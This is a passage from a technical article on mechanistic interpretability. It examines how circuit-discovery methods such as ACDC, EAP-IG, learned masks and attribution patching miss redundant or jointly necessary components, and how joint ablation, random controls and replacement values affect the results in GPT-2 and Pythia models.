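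The order of testing alone determines which member of an OR survives. By default, ACDC tests edges from later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, edges from higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Of two interchangeable heads in the same layer that feed the same node, it therefore keeps the lower-numbered one, even though a head's number has no bearing on what it does. On a task that tests induction heads, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing the lower-numbered heads first.

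In Gong and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small, the order of removal matters because the name movers and their backups interact. Removing whichever group goes second worsens performance by about 1.0, more than three times as much as removing that group from the intact model.

Running the procedure in several orders can help if one takes the union of the resulting circuits. With eight random orders, the union has a 127 in 128 chance of including both members of an OR of two. In the quorum, each order keeps the last four members it tests, so a given member has a 1 in 256 chance of being left out every time, and the union includes all eight members with a probability of about 97%. The union would not recover an OR of fifty, because each order keeps only one member, so eight orders keep at most eight. It would not recover the sum under ACDC's rule either, because every order deletes all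 fifty parts.

Chen, Parker and Arora also try eight random orders, but keep only the smallest resulting circuit. That is sensible if the aim is a compact circuit. In the earlier example, where the behaviour needs either c, or a and b together, c is tested first in a third of all orders. It is then deleted, which leaves a and b. The other orders leave only c. Trying eight orders makes it likely that at least one finds the smaller circuit, but keeping only that circuit discards the evidence that a and b offer a second route. The result is also not guaranteed to be as small as possible. Chen, Parker and Arora say only that no single further component can be removed, given the circuit from the previous threshold.

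Another option, which Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, is to keep the edges that appear in most runs. But in an OR of three edges, each edge survives in about a third of the pruning orders, so a majority vote tends to discard all three.

In their own experiments, however, majority voting worked well. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, where the next token should be D. They used five kinds of prompt that differed mainly in how common the tokens were, and ran ACDC three times on each kind, with new prompts each time. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same kind of prompt. Yet across the five models, circuits did almost exactly as well on the prompts from another run as on their own. Voting across runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

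They attribute this variation partly to redundancy, suggesting that small differences between prompts tip ACDC towards one route or another. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five kinds of prompt recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found for at least three of the five kinds closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. At least some of the edges that come and go must therefore matter as a group, rather than being unimportant edges that cross the threshold as the prompts change. This fits both redundancy and accumulation. The runs varied the prompts but not the order of deletion, so they don't measure how much of the instability comes from order.

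### Learned masks

Another way to search is to give each component an adjustable gate and train all the gates together, rather than deleting edges one at a time. A gate passes the component's normal signal when fully open and a corrupted signal when fully closed. The training objective rewards matching the model and penalises each component kept. After training, the procedure rounds each gate to open or closed. Subnetwork Probing does this for components, and Edge Pruning for edges.

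In the simplest version, training looks for the circuit with the lowest

damage + λ × (number of components kept),

where λ is the penalty for one component. In the OR, keeping both members costs 2λ, keeping one costs λ and keeping neither costs 1. For any λ below 1, the best circuit has exactly one member. In the sum, each part prevents 0.02 of damage and costs λ, so a penalty of 0.03 removes all fifty. In the quorum, keeping four members costs 4λ and keeping none costs 1, so a penalty of 0.1 leaves four, but a penalty of 0.3 leaves none.

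Learned masks avoid a fixed order of deletion, but their training objective favours dropping redundant components. Training can end at any of the equally good circuits, and the starting point may determine which. In Conmy and colleagues' OR test, both Subnetwork Probing and ACDC kept just one of the two heads, and Subnetwork Probing also kept several irrelevant nodes.

The following table shows how many members each procedure keeps in the three examples. For masks, the penalty λ replaces τ. The EAP-IG results assume enough points along the path.

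| Procedure | OR of two | Sum of fifty, τ = 0.03 | Quorum of four out of eight, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on single effects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| ACDC's rule | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cap on total damage | 1 | 49 | 4 |
| Learned mask | 1 | 0 | 4 |

### Finer components under a fixed threshold

The number of parts that add up to an effect depends partly on how one divides the network. Suppose removing a head causes damage of 0.3 and τ is 0.1, so the head stays in the circuit. If its output is instead divided among ten edges that each carry a tenth of the effect, removing one edge causes damage of only 0.03, so ACDC deletes all ten, although the network is the same. More generally, if an effect of size E divides evenly into n additive parts, pruning removes all of them once n exceeds E/τ.

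GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs but more than 200 times as many edges. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task with τ = 0.00398 and kept 443 of 32,923 edges. At that threshold, the bound for deleting every head and MLP would be 0.62, while the bound for the 32,480 edges they deleted is 129. Dividing τ by the number of parts would keep the bound the same, but the threshold might then be smaller than the random variation between prompts. The loss in practice depends on how evenly the network spreads its effects, since splitting a head into edges loses little if the head relies on one strong edge.

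Researchers often choose the threshold τ by trial instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 for each model and picked one that balanced a small circuit against a low divergence. This adapts the threshold to the graph, but the choice is still partly arbitrary. Moving one step up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three, so a large share of its edges may be there only because of the threshold chosen.

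A test that is coarser than the search can hide which edges the search deleted. If the test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, it restores many deleted edges. For the edges common to all five kinds of prompt, this raised measured accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. A circuit made of edges therefore needs a test that restores only those edges.

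### Greedy search on real tasks

Despite these problems, greedy search often does better than a ranking. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on the copying task, giving both the same number of edges. The table shows how often each circuit copied the right token.

| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG with as many edges |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% |
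| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% |

EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half the full model's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, it reached only 60% even with five times as many edges.

Redundancy may explain why a ranking fails, since it scores each edge without regard to which others are kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to a simpler problem, which is that the highest-scoring edges may not join up. An edge is useless if nothing in the circuit feeds into it or reads from it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that picking the top edges often leaves such dead ends, and uses a greedy search over the scores to avoid them. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* notes that disconnected edges can make a circuit look unfaithful even if the scores are good. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against simply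 taking the top edges, but it doesn't separate redundancy from poor connectivity. A fairer test would build a connected circuit from the EAP-IG scores and compare it with ACDC's at the same size.

ACDC also recovers much of what researchers have found by hand. Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method separated the edges of hand-built circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the IOI task, ACDC scored 0.87, Subnetwork Probing 0.82 and the gradient-based ranking 0.79. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the scores were 0.85, 0.81 and 0.69, in the same order. But the results depended heavily on the choice of metric. When ACDC used each task's own metric instead of KL divergence, its scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46, below those of both other methods. The hand-built circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers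 who built them may have missed redundant components.

Another reason to use greedy search is that it takes far less computation than testing every circuit. A graph with 32,923 edges has 2³²⁹²³ possible circuits, but ACDC needs only about one test per edge. One of Conmy and colleagues' IOI runs took eight minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, though runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The eight-minute run found nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, and these were enough to do the task. That is a good result for someone who wants a small working circuit, but someone who wants every head that takes part would be missing 17.

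The compact Pythia circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in every model except the smallest, and they always did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Removing the circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the others. The discarded edges therefore could not do the task on their own, so they did not contain a complete second circuit. They may still contain spare components for individual steps, because removing the circuit can also remove a spare head's only route to the output.

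## Removing the discarded components together

A direct check on a one-at-a-time test is to ablate all the discarded components together. If they are dispensable as a group, the behaviour should survive. Let U be the set of discarded components, those with |d(c)| < τ. For the OR, the sum of fifty parts and the quorum, U contains every member at the thresholds used earlier, and d(U) is 1 in each case. Joint removal therefore shows that the discarded components are necessary as a group in all three cases, but it doesn't distinguish between the cases.

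If the circuit C consists of everything outside U, ablating U leaves only the circuit running, so

d(U) = F(M) − F(C).

This is the signed faithfulness gap. A large value means the circuit is missing something. A small value is harder to interpret, because U may contain spares for components in the circuit. When Wang and colleagues left the backup and negative heads out of their naive circuit, the gap was only 0.1. ACDC's rule and learned masks keep one member of an OR, so removing the other does no damage. Joint removal is therefore most useful after each component has been tested individually in the intact model, since such testing tends to discard the whole group.

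### The procedure

1. On a first set of prompts, choose the score, the kind of replacement and τ. Estimate the noise floor, meaning the damage that a component with no effect could appear to do by chance. Set τ above it.
2. Measure each component's single effect on the same prompts, and collect those below τ in U.
3. Ablate all of U on fresh prompts, and measure the single effects again there.
4. Ablate any group within U whose members seem likely to work together. Compare it with random sets from U that have the same number of components in each layer.
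5. Repeat the removals on unrelated text and record the rise in loss.
6. Remove the components of U in growing numbers, in more than one order, and plot damage against the number removed.

The random sets in step 4 come from U because every component outside U has a single effect of at least τ. Removing random sets that included those components would do damage through their individual effects and make the group under test look harmless by comparison. Matching the layers also matters because an early component can affect everything the network computes after it.

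U as a whole has no such control, because no other set of that size lies below τ. The main safeguard is to measure the loss on unrelated text. If removing U ruins the model's handling of all text, the damage to the behaviour is weak evidence that U has a specific role in it.

The number of random sets limits what the comparison can prove. If the group under test were no different from a random one, there would still be a one-in-six chance that removing it did more damage than removing any one of five random sets. With nineteen random sets, the chance would be one in twenty. Five sets are enough only if the gap between the damage from the tested group and the damage from the random sets is very wide.

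### Noise and power

A joint effect can be easy to detect even if the effects of the individual parts are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose removing any one of the fifty parts lowers the score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of one part's measured effect is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, as large as the effect itself. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the effect only 17% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 785 prompts.

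Removing all fifty parts together causes damage of 1, fifty times the damage from removing one. If their effects vary independently across prompts, the standard deviation grows only about seven times, to 0.2 × √50, or 1.41, and the standard error over 100 prompts is 0.14. The joint damage is then about seven standard errors from zero, so 100 prompts are more than enough to detect it.

Independence is optimistic, since prompts that are hard for one part may be hard for the others. If the damage from each pair of parts has a correlation of ρ across prompts, the standard deviation of the joint damage is

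σ · √(n · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)),

where σ is the standard deviation for one part and n the number of parts. The table shows how much this matters with 100 prompts.

| Removal | True damage | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 0.02 | 0.02 | 17% |
| All fifty, ρ = 0 | 1 | 0.14 | Over 99% |
| All fifty, ρ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.34 | 83% |
| All fifty, ρ = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 17% |

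In the last row, the parts rise and fall together, so removing all of them is no more informative than removing one. More prompts would help in every row, but they would not help a test that removes one component at a time from the OR or the quorum, because removing any one member has exactly zero effect.

Joint removal also avoids the problem of running many tests, because it requires only one. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them.

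Step 3 uses fresh prompts because the effects measured on the first set are biased low for the components in U. A component can fall below τ because it does little or because the sample happened to understate its effect. With τ = 0.03, about 35 of the fifty parts would fall below the threshold, and their measured effects would average 0.01, half the true value. Those measured effects would sum to about 0.34, but removing the parts together on fresh prompts would do damage of about 0.69. The damage would look strongly superadditive even though the parts do not interact. Comparing the joint effect with single effects measured on the same fresh prompts avoids this mistake.

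### The induction community

The clearest published example concerns induction, in which a model copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used GPT-2 small's weights to score the match between the directions each head writes to and those later heads read from, then grouped strongly linked heads into five communities. One community has 30 heads, including the five that attend most strongly to the token they should copy.

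The other 25 are heads left out of a short list of induction heads, not strictly heads discarded after an ablation test. The paper describes them as "individually near-inert", but its ablation tables give the effect of removing a head on its own for only one of them, the previous-token head 4.11. The description is therefore plausible but mostly unsupported by published numbers.

To measure induction, the paper gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Nothing in the first block is predictable, but every token in the second block appeared 128 positions earlier. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The induction gain is

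G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block,

averaged over 32 prompts. In the intact model, the loss falls from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the second, for a gain of 12.40. A loss of 0.21 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 81%. If an ablation leaves a gain of G′, it has destroyed a share of 1 − G′/G.

In the paper, mean ablation fixed each ablated head's output at its average over the same kind of text used for the measurement, which was random blocks for the gain and ordinary text for the loss check. Each ablated set had five random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small.

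| Frozen heads | Number | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Gain destroyed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without the five | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All community heads | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

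Freezing the whole community almost completely stops the copying. The loss on the second block rises to 11.76, close to the 12.41 on the first. The comparison includes only five random sets, but the most damaging one destroyed 4.9% of the gain, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

In the table, removing 4.11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 heads destroys 13.5%, which is well within the range of the random sets. Removing them all together destroys 72.9%, so the interaction is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = 57.5 percentage points. A one-at-a-time test with a threshold of 5% would discard 4.11, although the model can hardly copy without the group it belongs to.

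One possible explanation is that other heads in the community can supply the induction heads with the preceding token's identity at each position once 4.11 is removed. Singh and colleagues found something similar in their small transformer, where any one of three previous-token heads was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy. The published ablations of GPT-2 small don't show which of the 24 heads would supply this information.

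Some of the 25 may also be weaker induction heads, since the paper took the top five by attention and the sixth is not different in kind. The result therefore shows that a list of five is far too short, but not how much of the remaining damage comes from heads that do some other job.

Whether the damage looks superadditive also depends on how the community is split. With three parts (the five induction heads, head 4.11 and the other 24 heads), the separate effects sum to 76.2%, less than the 94.7% for the whole community. With two parts, where 4.11 is grouped with the other 24, they sum to 133.7%, more than the whole. Comparing the total with the sum for only one split can therefore hide a large interaction inside one of the parts.

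The rise of 0.51 in loss on ordinary text means that the geometric mean probability of the right token falls by about 40%. Some of this drop is expected, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and a model that can't copy will predict them less well. Measuring the loss on the same text with the random sets frozen would show how much of the rise comes from freezing any 30 heads.

The paper repeated the experiment in five other models. The last two columns are medians over five random sets. The first kind of random set matches the community's number of heads in each layer, and the second matches only its total size and excludes the community's heads.

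| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
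| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The first row's layer-matched figure differs from the 1.9% above because it comes from new random sets. A share above 100% means the model did worse on the copy than on the original block.

GPT-2-medium is arguably a better example than GPT-2 small. Removing its five strongest induction heads together destroys only 4.7% of the gain, so they would seem to hardly matter even when tested as a group. Removing the other 42 heads destroys 75.4%, and removing all 47 destroys 93.4%, while removing random sets of either kind destroys 2.0%. The loss on the first block barely changes, from 12.60 to 12.52, so the model has lost its ability to copy but can still produce sensible predictions in general.

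The other four models provide weaker evidence, because removing random sets also does substantial damage in at least one of the two comparisons. For the large communities, this is partly because they take up so much of the network. In GPT-2-large, Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B, some of the five induction heads lie outside the community, so the column that excludes induction heads leaves out only three or four. In Pythia-160m, removing the whole community does slightly less damage than removing all of it except its three induction heads.

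### Groups that matter less

Joint removal can also leave a behaviour almost intact. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied IOI in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded strongly when a particular name was the indirect object. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit for that name by about 0.7, but ablating fifteen of them at once only reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 98%.

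This may be weaker evidence of backups than it looks. Each feature favours one name, and the prompts used a pool of 16 names, so most of the fifteen probably had little effect on any one prompt. The damage on a single prompt may have been closer to 0.7 logits than to fifteen times that. The model's average margin was 3.73 logits, so it could lose 0.7 and still choose the right name almost every time. The fifteen features also explained only 31% of the variance in the activation, so removing them left plenty of other information in place.

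Accuracy changes only when the answer does, so the drop in margin would be more informative. Removing components that act on different prompts also doesn't test redundancy the way removing components active on the same prompt does. Such a result supports the claim that these fifteen features are dispensable for accuracy on this task, but not that the model has replacements for them.

### Damage against the number removed

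Plotting damage against the number of components removed shows how the effect builds up. For the sum of fifty parts, the curve is a straight line. For the quorum, it is flat for the first four removals, jumps at the fifth, and stays flat after that. For the OR of two components, it jumps at the second removal.

These shapes are harder to see when the group is hidden among irrelevant components. If two of 100 discarded components form an OR and one removes all 100 in random order, the chance that both members have been removed after 50 removals is about 25%. Averaged over many orders, the curve therefore bends upwards, with about a quarter of the damage occurring in the first half of the removals and the rest in the second. An additive group gives a straight line on average. Removing components in order of their single effects, largest first, makes an additive curve bend downwards, because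 the later components contribute less. An upward bend in that order is therefore a good sign of superadditive damage, provided that the score is a logit margin and not accuracy, which can bend the curve by itself.

*Deneb-Vritra* provides curves for heads in Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When the names are moved to the wrong descriptions, Laya often follows the name rather than the description. The single-head ablations described earlier tested its 448 heads in a fine-tuned version on 80 questions. Removing one head changed the rate of following the name by at most 8.8 percentage points, a net change of seven questions. With so few questions, the difference between a small effect and none is mostly noise.

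The paper ranked the heads by how much they favoured the name on these 80 questions, then tested the effect of removing the top-ranked ones together on 160 questions about other subjects. The random columns are averages over five sets of heads, and accuracy is measured on questions with the names in their original places.

| Heads removed | Follows the name, top heads | Follows the name, random heads | Accuracy, top heads | Accuracy, random heads |
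|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | – | 90.3% | – |
| 5 | 66.2% | 72.6% | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

Removing the top twenty heads lowers the rate by 10 points, and removing the next twenty lowers it by another 24. Accuracy begins to fall at the same point as the larger drop, so the pattern may not mean that the heads compensate for one another until too few remain. A model guessing at random would pick the option with the misplaced name about 27% of the time, since half of the questions have three options and half have five. The 29.4% rate after 80 removals could therefore come from a model that has largely lost the ability to choose, rather than one that has stopped relying on names.

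The curve also depends on how the names are rearranged. The paper also tested a random shuffle in which no option keeps its own name. With that shuffle, the rate fell from 42.5% to 23.8% after five heads were removed, but was back up to 31.2% after 80. Each figure comes from only 80 questions, so small changes are weak evidence, but there is no sign of a steady decline.

Another joint removal in the same model worked much better. The paper blocked attention from the position where the model scores each option to the tokens of that option's name, in every head of four middle layers. This lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 19.4%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.0%. The intervention affected 64 heads, but it removed only one kind of connection from each rather than ablating the whole head. If removing whole components together damages everything, removing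 a narrower connection from all of them may still give a clear result.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* also ranked all the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect them to the five induction heads, then froze increasing numbers of them. Freezing the top 100 destroyed 0.6% of the induction gain, the top 300 destroyed 3.4%, and the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%. Random sets destroyed a median of 0.1% or less each time. If the damage per neuron had stayed the same as for the top 100, freezing the top 1,000 would have destroyed about 6%. The extra damage could come from an interaction between neurons, or from a ranking that puts some of the most important neurons after the first 300, since the weights alone don't reveal how much each neuron matters. Freezing random groups of 100 from within the top 1,000 would help separate the two explanations.

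### Testing random subsets

When a network has too many components to ablate one at a time, even finding U requires an estimate. On a 1,024-token prompt, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that could be patched separately. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) rank components with a gradient estimate similar to EAP's. They recompute the softmax instead of relying on its gradient, and they drop the gradient through one layer at a time to catch components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Then they measure the top-ranked components directly, which filters out those with inflated estimates but can't reveal important ones ranked too low.

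To check for these, they patch random subsets of components. Each component enters a subset independently with probability p. For each component c, they compute

e(c) = average damage from subsets that contain c − average damage from subsets that do not.

The other components appear equally often on both sides, so if damage is additive, their contributions cancel on average and e(c) estimates the single effect of c. Every run contributes to the estimate for every component, so the method needs far fewer runs than ablating each component separately.

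The next step turns these estimates into an upper bound. For each component outside the top group, Kramár and colleagues test the hypothesis that its single effect is at least θ. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two averages to have different variances. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |e(c)|) / s(c),

where s(c) is the standard error of e(c). A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. To conclude that no component was missed, they must reject the hypothesis for every one of them, so they use the largest of the p-values. The smallest θ that they can still reject is the bound. If the weakest case had an estimate of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.01, for instance, the 99% bound would be about 0.033.

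In one of their experiments, the bound picked up the largest missed component fairly early. In another, the ranking had missed no large components outside its top 1,024, and the bound kept tightening as they added samples. The test assumes roughly normal data without much skew. They suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the measurements instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable but would take more computation.

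The larger assumption is additivity. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact only in pairs, the expected value of e(c) is

d(c) + p · (sum of the interactions between c and every other component).

With interactions of any order, the same reasoning gives the sum of p^(|T| − 1) · I(T) over all sets T that contain c, because a subset that contains c includes the rest of T with that probability. For the four structures from earlier, this comes to:

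| Structure | True single effect | Expected e(c), p = 0.1 | Expected e(c), p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| AND of two | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum of fifty parts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Quorum of four out of eight | 0 | 0.003 | 0.27 |

Redundancy raises the estimate, so it makes the bound too cautious. Negative interactions, as in an AND, are more dangerous because they lower the estimate. In an AND of 100 components, removing c makes a difference only if the other 99 are all still present. With p = 0.03, that happens in about 5% of subsets, so e(c) is about 0.05 even though removing c alone would destroy the behaviour. The bound could then be low for a component that is essential. The same thing happens whenever the random subsets are so large that they usually break the behaviour by themselves. A smaller p avoids this, but each component then appears in fewer subsets,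 so the estimates need more runs.

A correct bound still applies only to single effects, so it can't rule out an OR or many small contributions that add up. To learn about the joint effect, one can draw the random subsets from U and raise p in steps to 1, where every subset is U itself. The average damage rises in proportion to p in an additive group and with p² in an OR of two. In the quorum, it stays near zero until about a third of the members are gone.

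## Ruling out damage caused by the ablation itself

When a behaviour collapses after several components are removed together, those components may have been jointly necessary, but there are three other possible explanations. The removal may have damaged the model so badly that it would fail at almost any task. The replacement values may have put later components into states that never occur in normal use. Or the ablated network may have switched to another computation that runs properly but gives a different answer.

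### General damage and failed controls

In GPT-2-large, the ablation fails both of the usual checks for general damage, the loss on unrelated text and the comparison with random sets. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that freezing the 184 heads of the induction community destroyed 108.5% of the copying gain but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the right token by a factor of about 120. Freezing random sets of 184 heads destroyed 20–24% of the gain. The community may well matter for copying, but a model this badly damaged would probably copy poorly anyway.

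The unrelated text must be text that the intact model can predict. Freezing the community in Pythia-2.8B hardly changed the loss on a first block of random tokens, which went from 12.78 to 12.68. But a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8, lower than the intact model's. A rise in this loss suggests damage, as in GPT-2-large, where it went from 12.56 to 14.73, but a stable loss is only weak evidence that the ablation did no damage.

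Pythia-2.8B also shows how a control can fail when it overlaps with the community being tested. The induction community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. If 20 of a layer's 32 heads belong to the community, only 12 others remain, so a layer-matched control, which also needs 20 heads, must take at least eight from the community. Removing the control destroyed 90.5% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the community, but 222 of the control's 443 heads were community heads.

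The size-matched control removed 443 heads, all from outside the community, and destroyed only 2.9% of the model's copying. Those heads were about three-quarters of the 581 outside the community. Losing 443 heads is therefore not enough by itself to stop copying.

But the size-matched control removes fewer heads than the community ablation does from the layers where the community is densest. It therefore can't rule out that removing as many heads from those layers as the community ablation does would stop copying, regardless of which heads were removed. A useful follow-up would be to remove the layer-matched control's 222 community heads and its 221 other heads separately. If the community heads did nearly all the damage, the control's overlap with the community would explain the 90.5%.

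Overlap with the community can't explain the control result in GPT-Neo-125M. Only two of the 32 heads in the layer-matched control came from the community, yet removing all 32 destroyed 97.1% of the gain. Removing a control with no overlap destroyed 63.5%. This model seems unusually fragile, since 43% of the variance in its residual stream lies along a single dimension, and deleting two random dimensions destroyed 60–98% of the gain. The paper treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than as evidence.

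A random set is also too weak a control for a group found by a search, because a search over many heads will usually find some set that looks important on the prompts it used. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore swaps the labels within pairs of prompts and repeats the whole selection. The real result has to stand out from what the same search finds after the swaps. Passing this test shows that the effect is not an artifact of the search, but it does not show that the set is minimal or unique.

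### Consistency and specificity

Ablating a set of components can do much more damage than ablating random sets even when the set isn't specific to the behaviour, because some components matter for nearly everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for this by comparing circuits across six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification (IOI) and multiple-choice science questions, in models from three families.

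They ranked components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of components, and the task's circuit consisted of every component kept for at least half of the prompts. They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

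Their consistency measure is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Their specificity gap for a task A is

(accuracy lost on A after removing A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A after removing another task's circuit).

A gap near zero means that the circuits of other tasks do as much damage to A as its own circuit does.

| Components | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
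|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of each, so the circuits looked necessary. But they were hardly specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

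The random controls for Gemma 2 2B may be limited by the same shortage of MLP blocks as those for Pythia-2.8B. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so 10% of its components is about 23. More than 90% of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. A circuit close to that size would therefore use most of the 26 blocks and leave too few for a matched control.

A small specificity gap rules out the claim that the circuit is a mechanism for one task in particular, but its components may still play a part in the task. An MLP block that prepares every word for later layers, for example, is needed for both IOI and addition. Even whole heads and MLP blocks can give a specific result. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

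A high gap also needs careful interpretation, because it is an average over tasks and can include tasks that the ablation didn't damage. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI, for example, left IOI accuracy unchanged. Median consistency was also only about 4%, so a neuron circuit covers very little of what any one prompt uses. If a jointly necessary set had low consistency, its members would differ from prompt to prompt, and removing one fixed list of neurons would miss most of them.

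### The replacement value

Damage from unusual activations tends to change with the replacement value, even when the same components are removed. Removing components together is especially prone to this damage because it introduces many artificial values at once.

The problem has been well known since at least 2024, when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed that a circuit's faithfulness score can change substantially with the ablation method. That year, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. Newer comparisons suggest that the choice of method matters most when replacing a large part of the network.

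*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares replacing components with zeros, mean values and resampled values. The measured effect of removal differed by at most seven points across the three methods. But when the paper kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, 33% of the model's predictions were preserved with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Removing all the components outside the circuit together also tests the circuit alone, so the result of a joint removal test can depend just as much on the replacement method.

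Zeroing made the circuit look better because some components outside it lower the logit of the model's answer, and zeroing them removes that effect. The logit can then end up higher than in the intact model. A joint removal test with zeros may therefore make the discarded components look more dispensable than they are.

Resampling isn't always the harshest choice. Bayat Makou and colleagues say it gives an upper bound on how well a circuit works alone. The disagreement may come from which other prompt is used. A near copy of the original leaves most of the information in place, while an unrelated text can insert conflicting information.

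Optimal ablation helps distinguish damage from losing a component's information from damage caused by a bad replacement value. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which studies whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes, replaced all components outside a circuit with constants, learned together to bring the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. This improved agreement for some circuits on the Python documentation task, but large gaps remained on IOI.

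If damage persists with jointly learned constants, a badly chosen constant is unlikely to be the cause, at least for the measure used in training. If most of the damage disappears, the original replacement probably caused it. This test requires the right answer to vary between prompts, because a constant can't carry information about a particular prompt but can supply an answer that is always the same.

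*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a stricter test of whether a component is irrelevant, in which any value the component takes on pretraining text should be an acceptable substitute. In the paper's early results, this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation, although the paper argues that using means loses little. A component that passes is dispensable in a strong sense, but one that fails may still be unnecessary, because a value from unrelated text can cause errors in later components.

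The replacement value also affects which components a one-at-a-time test discards. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues report that single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. Their ranking of heads by effect after other heads had been removed was more stable. For random replacements, they drew one value per head and used it both in the otherwise intact model and after the other removals, because a difference between two draws would otherwise look like an interaction.

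### Removing more can do less damage

Removing more components does not always cause more damage, as the earlier IOI figures for GPT-2 small showed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the IOI margin on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They replaced the ablated heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on a prompt with three unrelated names.

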